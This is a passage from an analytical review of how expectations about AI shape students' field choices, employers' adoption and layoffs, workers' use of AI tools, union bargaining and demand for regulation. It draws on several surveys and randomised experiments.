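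Even if forecasts did drive students away, they could be self-fulfilling in one way and self-defeating in another. Suppose there are 100,000 openings a year for new programmers and 120,000 graduates. A forecast that openings will fall to 80,000 then deters so many students that only 80,000 graduate. If employers can't fill the other 20,000 jobs and buy AI instead, the forecast has helped to cause the drop it predicted. But there is now one opening for every graduate, up from five for every six, so a forecast that computing graduates would struggle to find work would be wrong. Because a degree takes about four years, neither prediction can be tested on the class that started in 2026 until 2030.

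Researchers can already test the first step by experiment. *Adapting to AI*, a registered trial at a large US state university, is designed to give some undergraduates information about how generative AI has changed various occupations, and others a placebo. The researchers plan to link the students' answers to university records to see whether students change their degree as well as their opinion. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice*, also a registered experiment, randomly assigns people one of two pieces of information about AI's possible effects on the job market and measures which fields they then prefer. Both could show how strongly students respond to a forecast, which is one part of R. To estimate the rest, researchers would also have to track how employers respond when fewer graduates apply.

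## Employers' expectations: adoption, hiring and layoffs

Employers decide whether to buy AI and how many people to employ, so their expectations should affect jobs more directly than students' do. Several research teams have tested this by giving information about AI to some employers but not others, and comparing what the two groups planned or did afterward.

### An experiment with German tax advisers

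For *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) surveyed Germany's licensed tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025 and analysed 1,736 responses. The typical firm had nine employees, and three-quarters of the respondents were self-employed. The German Research Foundation, a public funder, paid for the study.

The advisers first estimated what share of the core tasks in four tax occupations a computer could already do. The researchers then randomly assigned each adviser to one of four groups. The control group saw only their own estimates again. The other three groups saw an animated chart comparing their estimates with official scores for the two lower-skilled occupations, the two higher-skilled ones, or all four. Everyone then gave new estimates and answered questions about their plans.

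The scores came from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, which calculates them as

score = 100 × (core tasks a computer could do) ÷ (all core tasks)

The technical feasibility scores were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. A score of 100% means existing technology could do each of a clerk's core tasks, such as bookkeeping and payroll. It doesn't mean that clerks will lose their jobs, since firms also have to buy the software, obey the law and keep their clients. The formula treats all core tasks as equally frequent.

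Nearly all the advisers guessed lower than the official scores. Brüll and colleagues call this underestimation, but guesses for clerks could not exceed 100%, and the advisers may have known something the scores leave out. Some said they still hired clerks because clients want confidentiality and a person to explain things to them.

Among advisers who saw all four scores, the average estimate rose by 13.1 percentage points for clerks, 12.2 for assistants, 9.1 for advisers and 9.3 for auditors. The table shows how changes in belief of this size affected the firms.

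| Outcome | Without the information | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to adopt AI | 71% | +9.4 |
| Plans further staff training | 76% | about +5 |
| Expected profit growth | 10.4% | +2.6 |
| Expected revenue growth | 12.2% | +1.6 |
| Expected wage growth | 6.3% | +0.3 |
| Planned hiring, as a share of staff | 13.6% | no significant effect |
| Planned dismissals, as a share of staff | 23.1% | no significant effect |
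| Posted a job vacancy | 1.3% | +0.15 (not significant) |

To calculate these effects, Brüll and colleagues used the random assignment to isolate the part of each adviser's belief that the chart had changed. They then estimated β(o), the effect on an outcome of believing that one point more of occupation o was automatable, and added up

effect = Σ β(o) × u(o)

where u(o) is the average change in belief about that occupation. This works only if the chart affected plans by changing these beliefs. Some advisers may instead have guessed that the researchers wanted to hear about AI. There is a little evidence of real interest, however. Among advisers who hadn't heard of AI tools for tax work, the information made them 2.4 points more likely to click on a link about such tools.

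The vacancy result is useful because it doesn't depend on what advisers said. Brüll and colleagues matched the firms to Germany's largest collection of job adverts and followed them from April to August 2025. Their conclusion that the data exclude even moderate effects is too strong, because the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.19 to +0.50 percentage points. Only 1.3% of firms posted a vacancy, so a fall of 0.19 points would mean about 15% fewer firms advertising. Four months is also a short time for a firm of nine people to change its hiring.

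### News about competitors and news about job losses

Employers may care more about what their competitors are doing than about what AI can do. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues tested this in *Innovation without borders?*, using a survey that the European Central Bank runs with the European Commission. The test took place in late 2025 and covered 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries. Half the firms learned how many similar firms had invested in AI, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. Most had guessed too low. The informed firms planned to spend 10.1% of their investment on AI over the next year, and the others planned to spend 8.3%.

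When a firm expected one percentage point more of its domestic competitors to invest in AI, it planned to raise AI's share of its own investment by 0.57 points. Beliefs about foreign competitors had no significant effect. This comes close to measuring the slope of R in the feedback model, although R is the share of firms that adopt AI and Baumann and colleagues measured the share of a firm's investment that goes to AI. Firms might follow their competitors because they fear falling behind or because they take the competitors' spending as a sign that AI works, and the experiment can't fully separate these motives.

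The evidence from Italy is weaker. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) gave similar information to half of about 3,000 firms in a Bank of Italy survey. The information raised the share planning to adopt robotics by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on plans for AI, though the researchers couldn't rule out a modest effect.

Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, followed German firms for a year after telling some of them about AI's productivity gains or adoption in their industry. Among firms where the respondent had a lot of authority over decisions, those whose beliefs had risen were more likely to have adopted AI a year later. This is the best evidence here that expectations change adoption and not only stated plans.

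A forecast of job losses can have the opposite effect on adoption. In November 2025, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues showed about 2,000 US and UK managers one of three two-minute videos (*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, 2025). One presented evidence that AI displaces workers, drawing partly on the Goldman Sachs report with the 300 million figure, another covered productivity gains, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies. The University of Notre Dame's ethics initiative funded the work.

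The displacement video lowered managers' intention to adopt AI by 0.4 standard deviations, so about two-thirds of those who saw it scored below the control group's average. It also lowered their staffing intentions by 0.2 standard deviations, mainly among American managers. The productivity video had no significant average effect, probably because most managers were already optimistic about AI.

If managers acted on these answers, the forecast would be partly self-defeating, because using less AI would make displacement less likely, and partly self-fulfilling, because hiring less would produce some of the job losses the video warned about. But the managers answered minutes after watching, and nobody checked what they did later.

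The official scores made tax advisers keener on AI, while the video put managers off. The scores described tasks and the video described lost jobs, which may be enough to explain the difference. Ownership could also matter, since a self-employed tax adviser keeps the profit from automation, whereas a middle manager may get only the unpleasant job of dismissing people.

### Surveys and counts of job cuts

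The best-known evidence for anticipatory layoffs, which employers make before AI does the work, is Davenport and Srinivasan's December 2025 survey of 1,006 executives around the world, reported in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (2026). Srinivasan heads the Return on AI Institute. According to the results quoted in *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, 39% had made low to moderate headcount reductions "in anticipation of AI", 21% had made large ones, and another 29% were hiring fewer people.

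These numbers are hard to reconcile with other evidence if they describe employers in general. If 60% of US employers had cut just 2% of their staff in anticipation of AI, about 1.5 million workers would have lost their jobs (0.6 × 0.02 × about 125 million workers). No count of AI layoffs comes close, and Yotzov and colleagues found that most executives expected AI to have no effect on employment at their firms over three years. Perhaps Davenport and Srinivasan reached unusually enthusiastic companies, or many executives included cuts that had several causes.

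Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) got much smaller numbers in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, which surveyed 734 US financial executives near the end of 2025. Most of the answers came from a regular survey that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The researchers asked how much AI had changed total employment at the executive's company and how much it would in 2026. Executives chose from bands ranging from a fall of more than 10% to a rise of more than 10%.

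When weighted to match the economy, the firms' answers imply that AI would reduce US employment by about 502,000 jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 262,000 to 741,000. Finance and high-skill services account for three-quarters of the estimated loss. Firms with at least 500 employees expected an average job loss of 0.7%, while smaller firms expected slight growth.

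In answer to an open question, half of the executives wrote that AI would not replace any roles or responsibilities, 44% described some replacement, and 6% were unsure. Angelo (2026), in *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year*, reported the 44% as executives who "plan on some AI-related job cuts". But a company can automate someone's data entry and give that person other work without cutting their job. The "9x" in the headline is also misleading because it compares the 502,000 jobs, a net change that can include posts a company never fills, with about 55,000 layoffs that employers announced in 2025 and blamed on AI.

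Goldman Sachs economists also counted announced layoffs, including only those for which the company named AI as the reason. They found 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The total leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, and the bank's model in June suggested a larger net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. But the total also includes every announced cut that a company blamed on AI, whether or not AI played a part.

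The number of layoffs that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work, counted a record 38,579 in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. AI didn't become less capable between those months, so the count is a poor guide to how much work AI can do. It may have fallen because a few large companies finished a round of cuts, or because employers became less willing to name AI as the reason.

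### AI as an excuse

Showing that expectations caused a layoff requires showing that the company wouldn't have made the cut without them. Many people suspect that companies cut jobs for ordinary reasons and then blame AI, a practice known as "AI washing". This supposedly appeals to executives because investors prefer a company that is modernising to one that hired too many people. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) repeats the claim that share prices often rise as a result.

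Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, reports evidence against such a reward. Ma and colleagues examined hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. The average share-price reaction to AI layoffs was close to zero, although some companies, such as the payments firm Block, saw a jump. This weakens the case for AI washing but doesn't rule it out, because executives may still hope for a jump when they announce layoffs.

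Sam Altman said in February 2026 that there was "some AI washing" and also some real displacement, but that he didn't know the proportions (Angelo, 2026, *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think*). Altman sells AI, so he has a reason to want people to blame it less. Employers are also willing to give other explanations, and by the autumn market and economic conditions had overtaken AI as the reason they gave most often for US job cuts announced in 2026.

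Amazon's explanations show how hard it is to classify even one company. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in June 2025 that AI would shrink the corporate workforce. Amazon cut 14,000 jobs that October, and Jassy then attributed the cuts to culture and to layers of management left over from years of rapid growth. His June prediction had given him a ready excuse to blame AI, but he didn't use it. Fortune (2026) reported that another 16,000 cuts followed in January.

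Amazon also expected to spend over $200 billion on capital investment in 2026, 60% more than the year before, much of it on data centres. Microsoft and Meta have said they needed to cut staff to free up cash for AI. Ma found other companies that laid people off before investing in AI, to pay for it. Lichtenberg reports that Andy Challenger, of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, similarly said in April that even where AI isn't taking over a job, the money for that job may be going to AI.

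Expectations about AI do cause these layoffs, but the company expects AI to earn money, not necessarily to do the dismissed workers' jobs. Meta could lay off a recruiter to help pay for chips even if nobody thinks software can recruit. Promises about AI that attract investment can therefore reduce employment at the companies that believe them, even if AI never replaces anyone there.

A recession would make excuses for layoffs even harder to identify. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a finding by Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs that firms have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. A company might want to automate its call centre for years but do it only when sales fall. The recession and AI would then both be real causes, and the company could truthfully cite either in its press release.

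### Whether AI had already made the jobs unnecessary

Companies may also have cut jobs because AI was already doing the work. If so, cuts should be more common where AI has brought higher returns. Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025, all from organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue that were testing or using AI agents or other automation. About 80% reported workforce reductions, and the rate was nearly the same whether returns were high, modest or negative.

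This counts against realised gains as the main cause, but the test isn't very sensitive. Only about 70 of the 350 organisations hadn't cut staff. If half of the sample had high returns, the margin of error on the difference between the two halves would be about 8 percentage points, so Gartner could easily have missed a small difference. Gartner also ran the survey itself, and its press release directs clients to a report recommending that they invest in people who can guide AI systems.

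The CFO survey found a similar pattern. Baslandze and colleagues calculated that AI had raised revenue per worker by about 0.6% in 2025, less than the productivity gains the executives believed they had seen. The gains were most strongly associated with better products and serving customers more effectively, and not reliably with cutting labour costs. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) found that in Europe, AI increased workers' output in the short run rather than replacing them. The gains and the layoffs are both real, but these studies show little sign that the gains led to the layoffs.

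Hoque, Davenport and Scade write in *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* that early AI layoffs often failed to deliver the expected returns and that some companies reversed course. Employers would be more likely to reverse layoffs if they had made them because they believed a mistaken forecast than if they had used AI as an excuse for cuts they wanted anyway.

The case that AI is actually displacing workers is stronger for late 2026. Goldman's economists report weaker payroll growth and higher unemployment in parts of the economy that use more AI, and job losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology roles. Replacement by AI would produce this pattern, but so would managers who stopped hiring because they expected AI to replace workers. Most of the evidence on returns from AI comes from 2025 or earlier, before agents could finish a day's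 programming on their own. A software company that cut staff in October 2026 may have had far better evidence that it could manage without them than one that cut staff in 2024.

### Why tax advisers kept hiring

The tax advisers came to believe that AI could do much more of their employees' work, but this did not measurably change their hiring. Executives of large companies, however, say they cut jobs because of what AI might do. These results can be consistent because the employers were in very different positions.

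Suppose a tax firm has 500 clients and ten clerks, each of whom handles 50. AI then lets each clerk handle 55. The number of clerks the firm needs is

L = Q/a

where Q is the number of clients and a is the number each clerk can handle. If the firm can find another 50 clients, it needs 550 ÷ 55 = 10 clerks and keeps everyone. If it can't, it needs 500 ÷ 55 ≈ 9.1, and one clerk's job is at risk.

German tax firms had good reasons to look for more clients. The government sets the fees for many of their services, so competitors can't easily undercut them, and a firm that serves more people keeps most of the gain. The law also requires a licensed adviser for many filings. Dismissing a clerk would have been risky because a firm that overestimated the software might have been unable to replace the person. In 2023 there were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk.

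Large listed companies have shareholders and often have plenty of applicants. According to Ma, managers who have spent heavily on AI are under pressure to show a return, and cutting jobs is a quick way to do it. The CFO survey fits this explanation, because large firms expected cuts and small ones, which most of the tax firms resemble, expected slight growth. But large firms also have more routine clerical work to automate, so this difference doesn't prove that investor pressure is the reason.

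The experiment also changed only one kind of expectation. The advisers learned what a government institute thought computers could do, but not that their competitors were cutting staff or that shareholders expected them to do the same. So the experiment can't show how often employers cut jobs because of a collective expectation that they may not share.

Researchers have shown by experiment that information changes employers' beliefs about AI, that these beliefs change their plans to invest in it, and, in Menkhoff's study, that some firms adopt it as a result. The claim that expectations lead to actual layoffs is still an inference, based mainly on what executives say about their own decisions. Researchers could test it directly by giving forecasts to randomly chosen large employers and following their payrolls for a year or two. It would be cheaper to follow companies that have already blamed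 AI for layoffs and check whether they later hired people for the same work.

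## Workers' expectations: what they use AI for and what they resist

Employees rarely decide whether their firm buys AI, but many can decide which tasks to use it for and how much effort to put into using it. The workers in the 2023 workshops expected to give AI menial tasks and check the results. The sociology of expectations began with bold promises that win money and allies, but modest expectations like these can also help people start using a technology and keep using it.

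### How modest hopes can help

**Low expectations** are modest or uncertain beliefs about what a technology will do. In *Sociology of Low Expectations*, Gardner, Samuel and Williams (2015) followed a British hospital team for a year. The team treated children with dystonia by implanting a pacemaker-like device that stimulates the brain. Dystonia causes involuntary and often painful muscle contractions.

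Families often arrived hoping for a dramatic recovery, because they had seen news stories and online videos of the children who did best. Some weeks before surgery, the clinicians met each family to agree on more realistic goals, a process Gardner and colleagues call "recalibration". One 16-year-old wanted to take the bus, write by hand and shave himself. The team told him that buses would probably remain difficult, that he should keep using a computer for writing, and that shaving might get easier.

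The clinicians had practical reasons for lowering families' expectations. Parents can't give informed consent if they misunderstand what an operation does, and disappointed families could damage the team's reputation. If a family still expected a miracle, the team didn't offer the treatment. Gardner and colleagues argue that hype helps a technology get started, while lower expectations may help it last once people use it, because everyone has agreed what counts as success. But they studied only one team and didn't compare it with a clinic that didn't try to lower expectations.

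The menial-task expectation could have worked similarly. A therapist who wants AI only for taking notes won't give up on it because it's bad at therapy. Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues found some support for this when they interviewed 13 people in British social work in early 2023 (*Reimagining AI in Social Work*, 2024). All opposed algorithmic decision systems, such as software that scores a child's risk of abuse, but they were interested in AI to reduce their paperwork. One described a career of "being overpromised and then feeling underdelivered to". Someone with that history may accept help with forms more readily than a plan to transform social work.

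Recalibration worked differently in the hospital, however, because the clinicians based their predictions on earlier patients, whereas workers in 2023 were guessing about a product less than a year old. AI also improved quickly afterward. Low expectations can get someone to start using a tool and then stop them from finding out what else it can do. For example, an accountant who decided in 2023 that a chatbot was only good for emails may never have asked a 2026 agent to reconcile the accounts.

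### Whether use stayed menial

Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) worked with Denmark's national statistics office on *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they surveyed about 18,000 people in 11 occupations, including law, teaching and software development. They found that 41% had used ChatGPT for work, and 21% had used it for a core task, meaning one that was very or extremely important to their job. Workers were as likely to use it for core tasks as for peripheral ones.

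Within about six months of the US workshops, many people were using AI for the main parts of their jobs. This doesn't quite contradict the narrative of AI as an effort-saving tool, because an important task can still be tedious. Payroll is a core task for a payroll clerk and may also be the one they would most like to hand over.

Workers may also have reasons to describe their use of AI as more menial than it is. *The presentation of self in the age of ChatGPT* (2025) argues that people let AI do the parts of a job that nobody sees, such as first drafts and summaries, and keep the visible parts that give their profession its prestige. One of its authors used to translate academic papers from Russian as a sideline, and found in 2016 that Google Translate could instantly untangle a sentence that had taken half an hour. A translator in that position has a reason not to tell clients, who might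 ask for a lower fee. The essay relies mainly on anecdotes and theory, so it can't show how common this is, but it does give a reason to be careful with surveys in which professionals say that AI only does the boring parts.

### The tasks workers want to hand over

For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers between January and May 2025 about tasks they did themselves. Their database, WORKBank, covers 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers first thought about whether they enjoyed a task and whether automating it might threaten their job. They then rated how much they would want an AI system to do it for them completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

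The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks. Few tasks drew a strong reaction, with about 7% averaging at least 4 and 6% averaging 2 or less. When workers were at least moderately in favour of automating a task, their most common reason was to free up time for high-value work (69%), and 47% said the task was repetitive. These answers resemble those from the 2023 workshops, although this time workers were considering agents that could do a whole task.

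The workers also rated how much human involvement each task needed, from H1 (the AI handles it alone) to H5 (the AI can't function without continuous human involvement). H3, an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 45.2% of occupations. That gives AI a larger role than menial work under human review, but workers generally wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary.

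Shao and colleagues asked participants how they imagined using AI in their daily work, and 28% expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45% distrusted AI's accuracy or reliability and 23% feared that it would replace them, so only about 6% of all participants mentioned a fear of replacement (0.28 × 0.23 ≈ 0.06). The question didn't mention job loss, and some people who would say they worry about it if asked directly may not bring it up themselves.

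Workers' desire for automation is a poor guide to what they use AI for or what companies build. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use of the chatbot Claude in the winter before the survey, though some of these occupations may be small. When Shao and colleagues matched tasks to start-ups funded by the investor Y Combinator, 41% of the matches were with tasks that workers showed little desire to automate.

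### The tasks AI is likely to reach

AI may be better suited to some of the work people enjoy than to the work they want to hand over. For *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 US workers to rate 171 tasks they knew well. The researchers counted a task as exposed to AI if it ranked in the top quarter of an index based on patents. Workers linked the exposed tasks more strongly with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with emotional awareness, relationships and meeting people in person.

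This doesn't fit well with the narrative that AI is a tool for saving effort. A journalist might hope AI will transcribe interviews and leave more time for writing, then find that the editor wants AI to do the writing. In the Danish survey, journalists and teachers who passed up time savings from ChatGPT tended to say using it would make their jobs less enjoyable.

Still, a patent shows what an inventor thinks a machine could do, which may differ from how employers will use it. Ranjit and colleagues also asked workers how they felt about the tasks, but not how they felt after AI had changed them. Someone who enjoys designing posters might enjoy it more with software that produces twenty rough versions. The researchers extended their results to 10,131 tasks by having language models imitate the workers' ratings, so the larger dataset is weaker evidence than the survey of workers.

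Workers also care how AI affects what others think of them. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, interviewed 24 people in early 2024. The IT and healthcare workers expected better working hours but feared losing standing, because others might think AI did most of their work. The waiters, bartenders and other service workers expected no improvement in their hours but thought that working with AI would raise their status.

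### When AI writes most of the code

Software developers have gone furthest in using AI for more than menial tasks. The AI company Anthropic says its model Claude now writes most of the company's code, while engineers increasingly direct and review that work instead of writing code line by line.

In 2023, workers expected AI to do menial tasks and people to review its output. People still review what AI produces for these engineers, but it now writes code, which was never a menial part of their job. The developers in the 2023 workshops came closest to predicting this.

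Anthropic is an extreme case because it makes the model, employs people who know it unusually well, and benefits when customers hear how much its staff rely on it. The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much of the work it does, since deciding what to build can take longer than writing the code. Anthropic's example suggests that a workforce can go well beyond using AI for menial tasks within a few years, but not that law firms or schools will do the same.

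### An experiment on beliefs and use in Denmark

If expectations determine use, giving people better information about AI should change what they do with it. Humlum and Vestergaard tested this in their survey by showing a randomly chosen group estimates of whether ChatGPT could halve the time an average worker needs for the tasks in their occupation without lowering quality. Two weeks later, they asked everyone again about their beliefs and use.

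The information changed what workers believed, and the change lasted at least two weeks. But the information had little effect on how much they intended to use ChatGPT and no effect on how much they used it.

Even without the experiment, the time savings workers expected from ChatGPT were only weakly related to their use of it. Workers already thought it could halve the time needed for about a third of their tasks. But among those who thought it could halve the time for a particular task, only 36% of previous users and about 3% of those who had never used it intended to use it for that task in the next two weeks. The correlation between expected time savings and past use was 0.19, so differences in expected savings accounted for only about 4% of the variation in use.

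Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers why they didn't plan to use a tool that could save them a lot of time. The main reasons were that they needed training (42%) and that their employer restricted its use (36%). Fewer than 9% said they feared becoming redundant or dependent on the technology. Among those who expected large time savings, 82% of financial advisers faced some barrier, compared with 35% of software developers.

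These barriers can hide an effect of beliefs. Suppose information persuades an extra 10% of workers that ChatGPT is useful, and half of them would start using it if they could. Use rises by 5 percentage points if everyone is free to use it, but by only 2 points if 40% are. The experiment measured the combined result of beliefs and barriers, so beliefs could still make a difference in an office with training and permission.

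The experiment also tested only one kind of belief, over a short period, using ChatGPT as it was in 2023. Since then, some employers have gone from restricting AI to requiring it. A worker whose manager requires AI for every report has little freedom to act on their own view of whether it saves time. In Menkhoff's study, by contrast, changed beliefs led to adoption where respondents had the authority to act on them.

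### Training intentions in Germany

Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023), in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, tested whether people who learn that machines could do their job prepare for it. In May and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, they surveyed 3,012 employed Germans. They told a randomly selected group of them what share of the core tasks in their occupation a computer or machine could already do. The figures came from the same research institute as those in the later experiment on tax advisers.

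Most people had guessed too low, especially in the most automatable occupations. In those occupations, workers who didn't get the information put their chance of taking further training at 37.6% on average, and the information raised this by 4.6 percentage points. The information had almost no effect in the less automatable occupations.

| | Humlum and Vestergaard | Lergetporer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
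| Information given | Time ChatGPT could save in their tasks | Share of core tasks a machine could do |
| Beliefs | Changed, and still changed two weeks later | More concern about future work (+0.10 standard deviations) and more change expected (+0.13) |
| Intentions | Little change in planned use | Likelihood of training up 5.8% and of retraining up 12.5%, relative to the average |
| Behaviour | No change in use over two weeks | No change in requests for training information |

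The last row is the German study's closest measure of behaviour. Respondents could request information about training programmes and ways to pay for them, and those who had learned how automatable their jobs were did so no more often than the others. Employers' restrictions can't easily explain this, since requesting information is much easier than taking a course. Perhaps some people said they would train because it seemed the right answer. Others may have thought information wouldn't help, since the most common reasons for not training were money (45%), lack of support from the employer (45%) and lack of time (35%).

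Both experiments suggest that changing a worker's expectations has little effect by itself, though neither followed people for long enough to rule out a delayed one. A clerk who reads about automation might, for example, wait to enrol on a course until their children start school.

### Employee sentiment and productivity

Even if an expectation doesn't change whether people use AI, it could affect how well they use it. Ma and colleagues analysed millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers anonymously, and compared the comments about AI with companies' financial results. They found that employees' feelings about AI were strongly associated with their company's productivity. They also measured how positively managers talked about AI in about 10,000 transcripts of calls with investors. Managers were consistently optimistic, but their optimism had no significant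 relationship with productivity.

Employees' comments about AI were much more negative than their reviews overall, and became sharply more negative after a company announced layoffs due to AI. Ma concludes that such layoffs are self-defeating, because frightened employees resist the technology that was supposed to make them more efficient. If so, employers' expectations are lowering workers' expectations and reducing the gains employers had counted on.

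This is plausible, but a correlation can't establish it. A company that is already doing well can afford good software and training, and its staff may like AI for that reason. Good management could also make employees happier and more productive. To separate these explanations, researchers would need something that changed employees' feelings about AI without otherwise affecting the company.

The result for managers has a more technical problem. If nearly all managers sound optimistic, there is little difference between companies to compare with productivity. The uncertainty in an estimated slope is roughly

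standard error = σ ÷ (s × √n)

where n is the number of observations, s is how much managers' optimism varies, and σ is how much productivity varies for other reasons. If optimism varies half as much, the estimate is twice as uncertain. Managers' beliefs could therefore matter a lot without showing up in the data, especially since executives choose their words carefully when investors are listening.

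### What Glassdoor reviews can show

Glassdoor's own figures also show employees becoming more negative. HRD's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative* reports that 81% of the reviews that mentioned AI in 2019 were positive about it. By 2026, 43% were positive, 53% negative and 4% mixed. Mentions of AI rose by 240% between May 2025 and May 2026. Fear of replacement was the most common complaint, appearing in 20% of the critical comments, and 14% objected to having to use AI. Insurance claims adjusters were 98% negative, while company leaders, recruiters and data analysts were among the most positive.

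These are percentages of comments, not of employees. Suppose a company has 100 employees who dislike AI and 900 who are content with it. If 20% of the first group and 2% of the second write about AI, the site gets 20 negative comments and 18 positive ones, so 53% of the comments are negative even though only 10% of employees dislike AI. The fall in sentiment after layoffs is hard to interpret for the same reason, since a layoff may prompt angry people to write without changing anyone else's opinion. The comparison with 2019 is also difficult because the few employees who mentioned AI then may often have been building it.

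The share of comments counted as negative also depends on how they are classified. Glassdoor counts a comment as negative if it appears in the "cons" box of a review. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* describes an analysis of 4,278 reviews of large US companies by the AIDE Institute, a research group that tracks how companies use AI. The analysis found much lower rates of negative reviews. The rate was highest, at 27.5%, where leaders' claims about AI went beyond what the company had done. It was 12.6% where leaders had promised a lot and delivered it, and 7.2% where companies had done more than they said.

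This pattern fits Gardner and colleagues' account of low expectations, since employees complained least where their leaders had promised least relative to what they delivered. But it is only a correlation, and AIDE uses its own measure of the gap between talk and action. Still, it suggests that managers who want staff to use AI may do better to provide one tool that works than to give a speech about transformation.

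### The Hollywood writers' strike

Film and television writers expected AI to threaten their work, and their union, the Writers Guild of America, was able to negotiate over it. The union struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Writers feared that studios would generate first drafts with AI and hire people only to revise them, which pays much less, according to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023). Mike Schur, a member of the union's bargaining committee, thought studios might tell writers "we don't need you" before the next negotiations in 2026. The studios had said it was too early to deal with AI and wanted to wait until 2026, as Fortune (2023) reported.

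The writers' contract doesn't ban AI. According to the Writers Guild of America West's web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a writer may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require it. The company also has to tell writers if it gives them AI-generated material. Most importantly, a writer who receives an unpublished AI-generated script gets paid as its first writer. If a first draft costs $100,000 and a rewrite costs $40,000, for example, this rule stops a studio from saving $60,000 by having AI write the draft and paying a writer only to revise it.

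The writers' prediction may therefore have been partly self-defeating, since they feared a particular use of AI and made it less profitable. Nobody knows whether the studios would otherwise have used AI that way on a large scale. Schur's more extreme fear had not come true by 2026, when the companies signed another contract with the writers, but the AI of 2023 might have been too weak to replace them anyway.

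The 2026 contract kept these protections and added fairly little. Companies must notify the Guild if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system, and the Guild can ask to discuss payment for writers, according to the WGA's summary. Health insurance was a key focus of the negotiations. Members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, a lower turnout than in 2023, when about 9,000 voted, Screen Daily reports. Under new terms the actors' union won in 2026, producers can use an AI performer only if it brings "significant additional value" over a live actor or a digital capture of one (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

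These agreements have limits. The writers' rules set the terms for hiring writers, but studios can still hire fewer of them, and according to the Guild's summary, the industry's contraction has already reduced the number of jobs. The 2023 contract also didn't stop studios from training AI on scripts they own.

Still, the writers' expectations clearly affected what employers could do, while changing the Danish workers' beliefs did not change their use of ChatGPT. Participants in the 2023 workshops also wrote AI policies, but no employer had to sign them. Workers' expectations seem to matter most where workers can choose how to do their jobs, as many software developers can, or where they can stop production until their employer agrees to terms.

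That power depends partly on what employers expect. A strike is much less of a threat to a studio that thinks AI could write its series. The current contract runs until May 2030, so both sides will have seen several more years of AI progress before they next negotiate.

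## Regulation: how expected job loss changes what people and legislatures want

Hollywood's writers won their protections by striking. Most workers can't stop production, so if they want protection from AI they depend more on legislators.

The sociology of expectations predicts that people's demands will depend on which narrative they believe. People who expect AI to eliminate millions of jobs have a reason to want higher unemployment benefits or a tax on automation, while those who expect a tool that saves effort can leave matters to existing workplace rules, as many participants in the 2023 workshops did.

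A narrative can change the law only if it changes what the public wants, politicians take up the issue, and a legislature passes a bill. Researchers have tested the first of these steps in experiments. The evidence for the other two comes mostly from the history of particular bills, which shows causes less reliably.

### Experiments on forecasts and policy preferences

For *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2023), Golin and Rauh surveyed 4,284 US workers in spring 2022. They asked workers how likely they were to lose their job to automation, robots or AI within ten years, and the average answer was 35%. A random half of the workers then saw their own answer next to the average from people in their occupation in an earlier survey.

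Workers who learned that this average was 50 to 100 points above their own guess wanted an average income tax rate 4 percentage points higher. They also wanted a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, about 2.2 times as large (an increase of 77 log points). They were no more inclined to retrain or change occupation, but said they were more likely to join a union.

These effects are large, but they come from very large surprises. Average fear in the broad occupational groups in Golin and Rauh's survey ranged from about 20% to 47%, so probably few people learned that their risk was 50 points higher than they had thought.

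The figures that workers saw reflected only other workers' fears. Golin and Rauh told some people that the number came from a study by expert economists at Oxford, who had in fact analysed the earlier survey. They told others that it came from people in similar jobs, and this description had a slightly greater effect on preferences for redistribution. Workers can apparently respond to their peers' expectations at least as strongly as to those of experts.

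Jeffrey (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Work*, got a different result. When people felt more vulnerable to automation, their support for redistribution stayed the same or fell. Support rose for several policies only when Jeffrey added rhetoric presenting the resulting inequality as unfair. According to IFOW's summary of the experiment, *Automation and the future of work*, the rhetoric was that the rich benefit from automation at workers' expense. Forecasts of job loss may therefore change what people want from government only if people are also given someone to blame.

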